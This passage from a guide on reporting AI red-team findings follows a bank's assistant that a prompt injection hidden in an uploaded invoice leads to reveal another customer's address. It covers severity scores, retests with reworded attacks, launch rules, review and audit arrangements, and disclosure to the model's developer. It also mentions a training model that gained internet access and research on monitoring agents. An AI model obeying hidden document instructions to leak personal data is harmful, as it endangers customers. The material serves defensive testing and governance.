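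If an attack changes only what the model writes, Microsoft labels it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. The poem and the bad advice about the court letter would both get that label. A bank that copied this classification would need a second process to grade harmful answers.

### Jailbreak scales

On 30 June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks that it modelled explicitly on CVSS. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on it too. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters add up scores for four things:

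- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

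The bank's address finding doesn't belong on this scale, which covers only help with cyberattacks. On it, the finding would probably score zero for capability gain, because the attacker learns nothing about hacking from the assistant, and would be rated informational. The bank can still use the scale's comparison with what attackers could do without the assistant. The finding is less serious for the many people whose addresses are easy to find elsewhere, and the customers in most danger are those who have taken trouble to hide theirs.

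Under Anthropic's draft, raters can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because no quick repair exists, or because a narrow jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result. This rule stops a developer from downgrading a serious finding, but it also stops raters from correcting a calculation that comes out too high, and people who report flaws already tend to overstate them. A jailbreak's discoverability score is 0 while a trusted researcher keeps the jailbreak secret and rises to the maximum once somebody publishes it, so the grade needs a date and someone has to check it again later.

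The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating. The rating covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

### The results side by side

Some testing tools grade severity automatically. The Dreadnode platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* bases the grade on the type of goal and a score for how fully the model complied. Complete compliance is Critical for goals about extracting personal data and High for goals about breaking content policy. The poem would rate just one level below the address, because the grade doesn't account for how many people an attack reaches or whether they can recover. At the bank, a human reviewer would have to change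 the grade.

| Scheme | Address finding | Insulting poem |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 5.3 (Medium) or 7.1 (High) | 0 |
| OWASP AIVSS 0.8, weak safeguards | 7.6 or 8.5 (both High) | 3.4 (Low) or 4.9 (Medium) |
| Microsoft | Critical | Content-related issue, no grade |
| Dreadnode platform | Critical | High |
| Anthropic's draft scale | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The poem gets two AIVSS scores, depending on whether the rater counts the assistant's tools and independence even though the poem uses neither. If the rater counts them, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 is rated Medium.

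Microsoft's classification works best for the address finding, and CVSS works best for the poem. A bank could reasonably start with any of the first three schemes, as long as it names the scheme and version and shows the choices behind the grade, so that readers know what "high" means.

### How far raters agree

Trained people often disagree about CVSS scores, even for ordinary software flaws. In a 2024 study, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they filled in some entries inconsistently for very common types of flaws. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent gave different severity ratings from their first. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

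The study used an earlier version of CVSS and did not cover AI systems. Raters could well agree less on AI findings, since they have less experience with them and have to judge things like how unpredictable a model is.

The bank can easily check its raters by having two people grade all nine successful goals separately and then compare grades. If one rates the address finding Medium and the other High, the report should give both grades and the reason for the difference. Here the grades would differ because of a single choice about confidentiality, which a manager can settle by asking what happens to a customer whose address gets out.

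### A score or a written argument

The main argument for a single score is speed. An engineering team with 200 open findings can't read an essay on each, and a score can trigger an automatic deadline, such as a week to repair anything rated Critical. A shared scale also gives outsiders some leverage in arguments about severity. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and its leader, Adam Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are. Anthropic presents its scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

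A score works less well for a release decision because it hides the assumption that matters most. A board that sees "5.3" can't tell that the score would have been 7.1 if the rater had taken the danger to one victim more seriously. With a written argument, the board can see that assumption and challenge it. The most developed form is the safety case, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk.

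Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a full-length example of this. One part divides the argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause disasters on their own into eight numbered claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and gives an overall assessment. Critics can dispute one claim without disputing the whole argument. But Anthropic wrote the report about its own products. The report is also 186 pages long, and a long argument can persuade readers by its length alone.

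The bank doesn't need anything near that length. It can use a grade to put findings in order and write a paragraph for each one that might delay the launch:

> Anyone with an ordinary login who knows another customer's name can probably get that customer's address within a few tries. Customers hiding from someone violent are in the most danger. We cannot undo a disclosure, and we have no alert that would reveal one. If attackers upload ten hostile documents a month, we expect three or four disclosures, but ten is a guess. We would lower the grade if the look-up tool refused requests about other customers.

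The last sentence is the most useful to an engineer because it gives the conditions that would change the grade. The paragraph also includes the caveat that nobody knows how many hostile documents will arrive. If twenty arrive each month, the estimate doubles, but the recommendation stays the same.

### From findings to a recommendation

A recommendation is easier to trust if the organisation set its release thresholds before the test. Stelling and colleagues describe thresholds in pairs. If a measure of risk reaches a given level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if it can't, development or release stops. For the bank, one pair could be that if the assistant can read account records, the look-up tool must refuse every request about a customer who isn't logged in.

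Leading AI developers have mostly not been this specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in 9 developers' policies. But when Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 developers' published frameworks, every one scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The assessment covered only what the companies had written down, so their actual practice may be better. Several companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide.

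The bank wrote its rules in September, before the testers started. Its report sets each rule beside the October result:

| Harm | Rule from September | Result | Recommendation | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's data reaches another | Any reproduced success blocks the launch | 7 of 20 reruns | Do not launch until a fix passes a retest | Head of engineering, 26 October |
| Money goes to a stranger | No successes, and a payment rule that works without the assistant | 0 of 100 attempts, and the payment rule is in place | No reason to delay | Payments manager, yearly check of the rule |
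| The assistant writes insulting text | No limit before launch, but a fix within three months | 18 of 20 reruns | No reason to delay | Product owner, 31 January 2027 |

No threshold in the table depends on a success rate alone. A limit of 5 per cent for disclosed data, for example, would commit the bank to accepting some disclosures, and a 20-run test couldn't verify that the system met it. A rate would make more sense for harms that matter little to customers.

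Each fix has one named owner, because fixes assigned to a whole team tend to be delayed. The bank may not control the date if the developer has to make the repair. Gleave reports that developers decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a finding. The bank's table should therefore include something the bank can do in the meantime, such as switching off document uploads.

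The report then has to tell whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk what could still go wrong after the fixes. A one-word rating is a weak description, but it is still useful if it is recorded and people can see it change. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Readers could see that the company's view had worsened, but not by how much. The bank can do better with a sentence such as "We expect about one disclosure a month if ten hostile documents arrive."

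Testers won't always agree on the recommendation, and the report should record who disagreed and why. At the bank, the fraud investigator wants to keep document uploads off for the first three months, because hidden text in a file might still cause the assistant to open false disputes. The two security testers think it is enough to stop the assistant from opening disputes while it processes a file. If false disputes appear in December, the bank will already have a written explanation and remedy. Without that record, the managers would probably assume the testers had all agreed.

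### The UK institute's guidance on safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in 2025. The guidance is for companies that develop the most capable models and want to stop people misusing them, but its five steps also suit a deployer. The bank could complete them like this:

| Step | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | No customer can obtain another customer's data through the assistant, even by uploading a hostile file |
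| Describe the safeguards | The system instructions, the filter on outgoing messages and the limits on the look-up tool |
| Gather evidence that they are sufficient | The October test, the retests and a direct check of the look-up tool |
| Plan how to reassess them after release | Retest after any change to the model, instructions or tools, and after any report of leaked data |
| Justify whether the evidence and the plan are enough | A written argument that names the weakest evidence |

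The order matters most because a team that starts by describing its safeguards will tend to define success as whatever those safeguards already do. The bank's filter on outgoing messages might do well in a test of whether it blocks swear words, but the requirement in the first row is different, and the address got past the filter 7 times in 20.

The fourth step is easy to neglect once the product is live. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent when it gains a tool, a model or a memory store, when new attack techniques appear, and at regular intervals. The bank has switched off automatic model updates, so it can at least choose when a model change will require a retest.

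### Retesting the fix

On 26 October, the bank's engineers added a filter that rejects uploaded files containing phrases like those in the test file. The testers then uploaded the original file 20 more times, and the attack never worked.

That result is good evidence that the filter does something. If the attack still worked 35 per cent of the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 1 in 5,500. But the attack may still work sometimes, because 20 failures in 20 runs rule out only success rates above about 14 per cent, by the calculation for clean results. At 14 per cent, ten hostile documents a month would still reveal one or two addresses. The testers would need about 300 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to this one file.

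Real attackers won't use the bank's test file, so the testers also wrote eight new versions of the hidden text. Some were more polite, one was formatted as a table, and one was written as if it came from the bank's compliance department. They uploaded each version five times.

| Test after the first fix | Addresses disclosed | Rate | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0 of 20 | 0% (upper limit about 14%) | The filter usually stops this wording |
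| Eight reworded files | 4 of 40 | 10% (95% interval: 4% to 23%) | The weakness is still there |

The fix blocked only the attack's wording. The assistant still follows instructions in documents, and the look-up tool still returns other customers' records, so the launch still can't go ahead under the September rule.

The 10 per cent average may also understate the risk, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will keep using it. All four disclosures came from two of the eight versions, which together worked in 4 of 10 runs. That is close to the original 35 per cent, although ten runs are few and picking out the successful versions afterwards exaggerates their rate. The interval of 4 to 23 per cent also treats the 40 runs as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

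A careless report could make this fix look much better by pooling both tests. That gives 4 successes in 60 runs, so the bank could announce that it had cut the success rate from 35 to 7 per cent. Rerunning the original file more often would lower that figure further. A retest report should therefore list results for the original attack and the new versions separately, and state how many new versions were written and by whom. Ideally, someone other than the engineers who built the fix writes them, because those engineers will tend to think of wordings they have already blocked.

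The engineers' second fix changes the look-up tool so that it refuses requests about anyone other than the logged-in customer. The head of engineering has until 13 November to deliver it. An engineer can check most of it without the model, by logging in as customer A and requesting customer B's record directly. If the tool always refuses, hidden text can't make the assistant reveal another customer's record by this route, however it is worded, because the assistant never receives the record.

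The testers should still rerun all nine files and read the tool logs as well as the replies, because in four of the original reruns the assistant fetched B's record without showing the address. They should also try ordinary requests that the new restriction might block, such as those from customers who hold joint accounts or manage a parent's money under a power of attorney. If the tool locks these customers out, staff will be pressed to loosen the restriction, and the weakness could return without anyone retesting.

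## Who reviews the report before a release decision

The bank's September rule blocks the launch if anyone can reproduce an attack that reveals one customer's data to another. The product owner has a launch date to meet, which is a reason not to enforce the rule. Before the test, the bank therefore decides who will receive the report, how much detail they will get, and who can stop the release.

| Recipient | What they get | What they can do | When a critical finding must reach them |
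|---|---|---|---|
| Head of engineering | Full findings, with transcripts and test files | Switch off a feature and build the fix | Same day |
| Chief risk officer | Full findings | Stop the launch, or take a live assistant offline | Same day |
| Product owner | Full findings, without the test files | Launch, delay or limit the assistant, provided it meets every September rule | Same day |
| Privacy officer and in-house lawyer | Full text of findings about personal data or legal duties | Advise, but not hold the report back | Same day |
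| Board's risk committee | A two-page summary, plus the full text of any finding that breaks a September rule | Accept the remaining risk, or lift a stop | Two working days |
| Internal audit | The full report and all earlier drafts | Check that nobody altered the findings and that the fixes happened | With the final report |
| Fraud and complaints staff | One page on what to look out for | Spot the attack once customers use the assistant | Before launch |

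The chief risk officer can stop the launch alone, but only the board's risk committee can lift the stop. A mistaken launch could help a violent former partner find a customer's home, which is worse than an unnecessary delay of a few days.

The test file is a working attack, so only the engineers who build and check the fix get a copy. The lead security tester writes the committee's summary, because a product team could write an accurate one that leaves the finding that blocks the launch until the second page.

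### How fast a critical finding should travel

The deadlines run from when a tester reproduces the failure, since a finished report may take weeks. The testers reproduced the address disclosure on 19 October, so the head of engineering and the chief risk officer should have received a phone call and half a page of notes that day. For routing, the bank treats any finding that breaks a launch-blocking rule as critical, whatever its CVSS score. Otherwise people would delay the call while they argued over whether the finding was Medium or High.

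Once customers are using the assistant, the limit drops from a day to an hour, and the person on call can switch off document uploads without asking anybody.

People can take much longer to act on an alert than software takes to raise it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to give the order. The bank should set a deadline for the decision as well as for the alert.

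### Reporting past the product team

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) sets out independence rules for teams that attack the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy. The rules concern business plans rather than model behaviour, but they also suit the bank's test. Janssen considers a team compromised if it reports to the person whose plan it is testing, if it has a financial interest in what happens next, or if management can narrow its scope after commissioning it or edit its findings before the board sees them. If management refuses the team access to something, the team must be able to report the refusal as a finding.

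Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tried this design in real organisations. The case for it rests mostly on incentives. At the bank, a product owner who got the report first could ask the testers to call 7 disclosures in 20 runs "intermittent", or to pool the two retests after the first fix so that the rate came out at 7 per cent. Either request might sound reasonable in a meeting, but the board would then read a report that made the September rule seem open to interpretation.

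It is fair to object to bypassing the product team, because testers make mistakes, the product's engineers know the system best, and people who feel ambushed stop cooperating. The bank therefore tells the product owner about the findings on the same day as the chief risk officer. The product owner can challenge the facts straight away but can't delay the committee's copy, which comes directly from the lead tester.

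### Why management's response is a separate document

Under Janssen's rules, management may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings. If the bank's report wrongly stated that the assistant had looked up customer B's record without showing the address in five reruns, the head of engineering could point to the log and have the number changed to four. Changing "a violent former partner could find a customer's new home" to "limited contact data may be exposed" would be softening. The product owner might sincerely think the original wording alarmist, and can argue that in the response:

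> We accept that the assistant disclosed a test customer's address. We will not launch until the changed look-up tool passes a retest. We do not accept the fraud investigator's advice to keep document uploads off for three months, because stopping the assistant from opening disputes while it reads a file removes the same risk and affects customers less.

If the managers had worked this into the testers' report, the committee would not have known whose judgement it was reading. The disagreement over uploads would probably have become a vague sentence about "appropriate controls". With two documents, the committee can see that one tester wants something the managers have refused, and can ask the tester and the managers why.

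The committee then records its decision as one of Janssen's five options: approve, approve with conditions, defer, redesign or reject. It also records the weak or missing evidence, management's response and the events that would reopen the decision. For the bank, the entry could be "Defer until the look-up tool passes a retest. Review again if the model version, system instructions or tools change."

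### Reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence or protection OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation, and monitoring of all the model's activity |
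| Staff use | The internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it, plus the filters against misuse that the public version will have |
| Public release | Customers and their systems | Wider safety tests, a system card, a second look at alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

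OpenAI calls it a major change in risk when staff start using a model, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build its products. The bank's assistant would also become more dangerous once employees connected it to real account records, even if no customer could use it yet. Many organisations would still treat an internal trial as too informal to need a review.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine a release decision at any stage, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce that risk. If it judges the risk acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might fail. Any employee can propose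 that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The board committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model on two occasions, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Critics still doubt the committee's independence. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the board of the profit-making company. Kolter is one of the two, which helps, but largely the same people still control both the company and the body that should restrain it.

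In its public documents, Anthropic puts more weight on having outsiders review a written argument. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

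This disagreement is more open than anything in OpenAI's account of its internal reviews, but METR didn't publish it until 5 November. A review published months after a release can correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it can't delay that release. The bank's committee therefore needs the testers' report before it votes.

### Legal privilege

Companies sometimes have a lawyer commission a test to try to keep the report out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so if the bank knows that its look-up tool returns other customers' records, it can't make that fact secret by having a lawyer write it down.

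Most of the relevant rulings concern reports on data breaches. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant to investigate. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. A court in Washington, DC, ruled similarly in 2021 against Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked. Clark Hill had shared its consultant's report, which included advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI.

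Other companies have kept their reports private. The retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a court in Minnesota protected most of the material from the second. In 2017 a court in California let the credit agency Experian keep Mandiant's report private, partly because Experian's own incident response team had never received the full version.

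The Experian ruling shows why privilege can make systems less safe, because the company strengthened its legal claim by keeping the report from people who could have used it for repairs. In interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations and restricted who inside the client company could see the conclusions.

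The closest ruling on AI testing concerned tests run by a company's opponents. Lawyers for authors who were suing OpenAI over copyright had prompted ChatGPT about the authors' books, and OpenAI asked to see all of their tests, including those that did not help the authors. In August 2024, a federal judge in California decided that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking and that the authors had to disclose only the tests behind the examples in their complaint. The ruling gives good protection to tests that lawyers design for a particular case. A company testing its own product before launch is in a different position, because it needs the results whether or not anyone sues. No court seems to have ruled directly on that situation.

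Lawyers have a reasonable argument for keeping the report privileged. A company that expects its own report to become the main evidence against it may test less, or tell its testers to write less. A report showing that the company knew of a weakness and did not fix it is also very damaging in court.

But seeking privilege would do the bank more harm than good. The bank ordered the October test to decide whether to launch, and engineers, managers and the board's committee need the findings, so a court following the Capital One ruling would probably order disclosure anyway. The bank should commission the test as ordinary business and circulate the report freely to the people in the routing table. Its lawyer can write a separate confidential memo on what the bank might owe and to whom. These rulings come from US trial courts, and the rules differ elsewhere, so the lawyer should confirm the arrangement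 before the test starts.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reporting lines don't protect testers who expect to lose their jobs for using them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

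Part of the dispute concerns communication with METR, an outside evaluator. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researchers communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. If that account is right, the disagreement is more about what the researchers shared and how than about whether they could talk to METR. An outsider can't settle this from the public statements without seeing the messages and the policy in force when the researchers sent them.

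In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what is allowed, and many will avoid raising disagreements that would have been acceptable.

OpenAI's later arrangements with outside assessors set tight rules for talking to staff. On 16 November, it announced pilots with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under Apollo's own terms,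 quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The confirmation rule serves a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to retract. The contact rule is harder to defend, because an employee who isn't on the list would have to become known to the company before raising a concern quietly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

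The bank could avoid much of this by agreeing on a page of rules before the test. The rules should specify which outsiders testers may speak to, what they may share and through which channel. Any tester should be able to call the chair of the risk committee without asking permission. If a manager wants to discipline a tester during the test or in the months after, somebody outside the product's chain of command should review the case first.

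### What an outside audit would add

The bank can check most of its own claims, and an engineer can test the look-up tool in an afternoon. Claims about the most advanced models are harder for outsiders to check because much of the evidence is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep access to this evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The auditors would verify the developer's safety and security claims and assess its models and the organisation as a whole, including how it uses models internally and who makes safety decisions.

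Each audit report would have the same structure: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. The report would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. If an assumption stops being true, the conclusion no longer holds. The bank can do the same. Its October results hold for the developer's model version of 12 August and system instructions version 14, and the new look-up tool makes some of them out of date.

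The level of assurance shows readers how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels. As the level rises, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and their scope widens from mainly a particular system to the company's systems and processes as a whole. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

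Many of the 48 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have something to gain if audits become standard. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations on demand for audits, though the proposed report structure seems sensible regardless.

A more basic objection is that auditors may have nothing firm to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and argues that developers should publish more of the evidence itself. This seems right about the largest risks. An assurance level describes how much access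 the auditors had, and readers could mistake it for a measure of how well anyone understands the danger. The objection is much weaker for a claim such as "the look-up tool refuses every request about another customer", because an auditor can test it.

### Who pays, and what access the reviewers get

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

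Some reviewers in 2026 took no fee. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the terms of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms on which the non-profit will check OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
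|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models for the work | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, with about fifteen staff interviews | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
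| Company's right to cut the text | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information |
| What the reviewers may disclose about cuts | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on what it removed | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level", although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In the NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

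Anthropic uses similar language for METR and seems to have gone further in putting it into practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. It also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

Money is only one source of pressure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, has a different kind of conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered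 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR's record shows more independent judgement than the criticism suggests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and published its conclusion that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that argument.

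Outsiders with enough access also find things that insiders have missed or left undone. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring an important type of training run when the test began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

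The bank will pay its testers, as most deployers do, so it can't claim this kind of independence. But it can have the risk committee commission the test, set the fee in advance, and hire someone else to make the repairs. The report's conflicts-of-interest section should state these three arrangements and any earlier work the testers have done for the product team.

### Whether the company may edit the text

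Brundage and colleagues let a developer correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, the same right Janssen gives management. In practice, developers also insist on removing confidential information, and these redactions can be extensive. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

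METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was strongest. That is a loss, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction need not be this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which carries a notice that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers therefore learn more from a statement of how a company used its legal right to redact than from the right itself. The bank's contract with any outside reviewer should require such a statement on the report's first page.

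OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, a clause worth copying. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from it about the systems that have had the least outside scrutiny. The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

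Comparing drafts can reveal edits that a redaction notice wouldn't show. When METR published its May review of Anthropic's report, it released both the original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. The bank can do the same internally with little extra work, because internal audit already receives every draft. If "anyone with an ordinary login" became "a sophisticated attacker" between the second and third drafts, an auditor could ask who changed it and on what evidence.

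## Telling the model's developer and other affected companies

The bank's engineers can repair the look-up tool, but they can't retrain the model that acted on the hidden text in the invoice. Other companies use the same model, and some have probably connected it to their own customers' records. Those companies stay exposed if the bank fixes its tool and tells no one. But forwarding every finding to the developer would waste its time on faults that exist only at the bank.

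### Working out whose weakness it is

The bank can usually locate a weakness by removing parts of the system and repeating the attack. Its testers did this for the address finding on 20 and 21 October.

| Test | Result | What it points to | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as customer A and ask the look-up tool for customer B's record, without using the model | The tool returns the record | The look-up tool | The bank's engineers, and the supplier if the bank bought the tool |
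| Send the hidden text to the bare model, with a dummy look-up tool and invented records | The model requests the second customer's record in 12 of 20 runs | The model | The developer |
| Put the bank's instructions and filter back, one at a time | No clear change | Neither of them causes the failure | Nobody new |
| Send the same text to another developer's model | That model requests the record in 5 of 20 runs | A weakness that several models share | Both developers, or a coordinator |

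The address finding therefore has two causes, and different companies are responsible for them. The bare model made 12 look-ups, close to the 11 in the bank's own system (7 disclosures and 4 look-ups that never reached the screen). The bank's instructions therefore seem to do little to stop the attack, although 20 runs could easily be too few to show a modest effect.

Two of these tests attack other companies' services, whose terms of use may forbid this. The bank should get written permission first.

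The notice to the developer can reuse most of the finding, including the test file, but can leave out the bank's system instructions and the design of its tools. A paying customer can also use the security contact in its contract, which is likely to get a faster answer than a public form. The bank doesn't know which other companies use the model, so it should ask the developer to warn them.

The insulting poem comes from the model too, but it isn't worth reporting. OpenAI (2026) gives rude language as an example of what its Safety Bug Bounty does not accept.

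### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and publishing later on agreed terms. It has five steps:

1. **Private notice.** The finder sends the evidence, states whether anyone has published the attack, and proposes a date for publication. The bank does this on Thursday 22 October.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The developer confirms that somebody has the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises this within three business days, which for the bank would be 27 October.
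3. **Reproduction.** The developer repeats the attack and tells the finder whether it worked. For an AI flaw, the answer should include how often.
4. **Fix.** The developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the finder tries the attack again, including reworded versions.
5. **Publication.** Both sides publish on the agreed date, so that other people can protect themselves and the finder gets credit.

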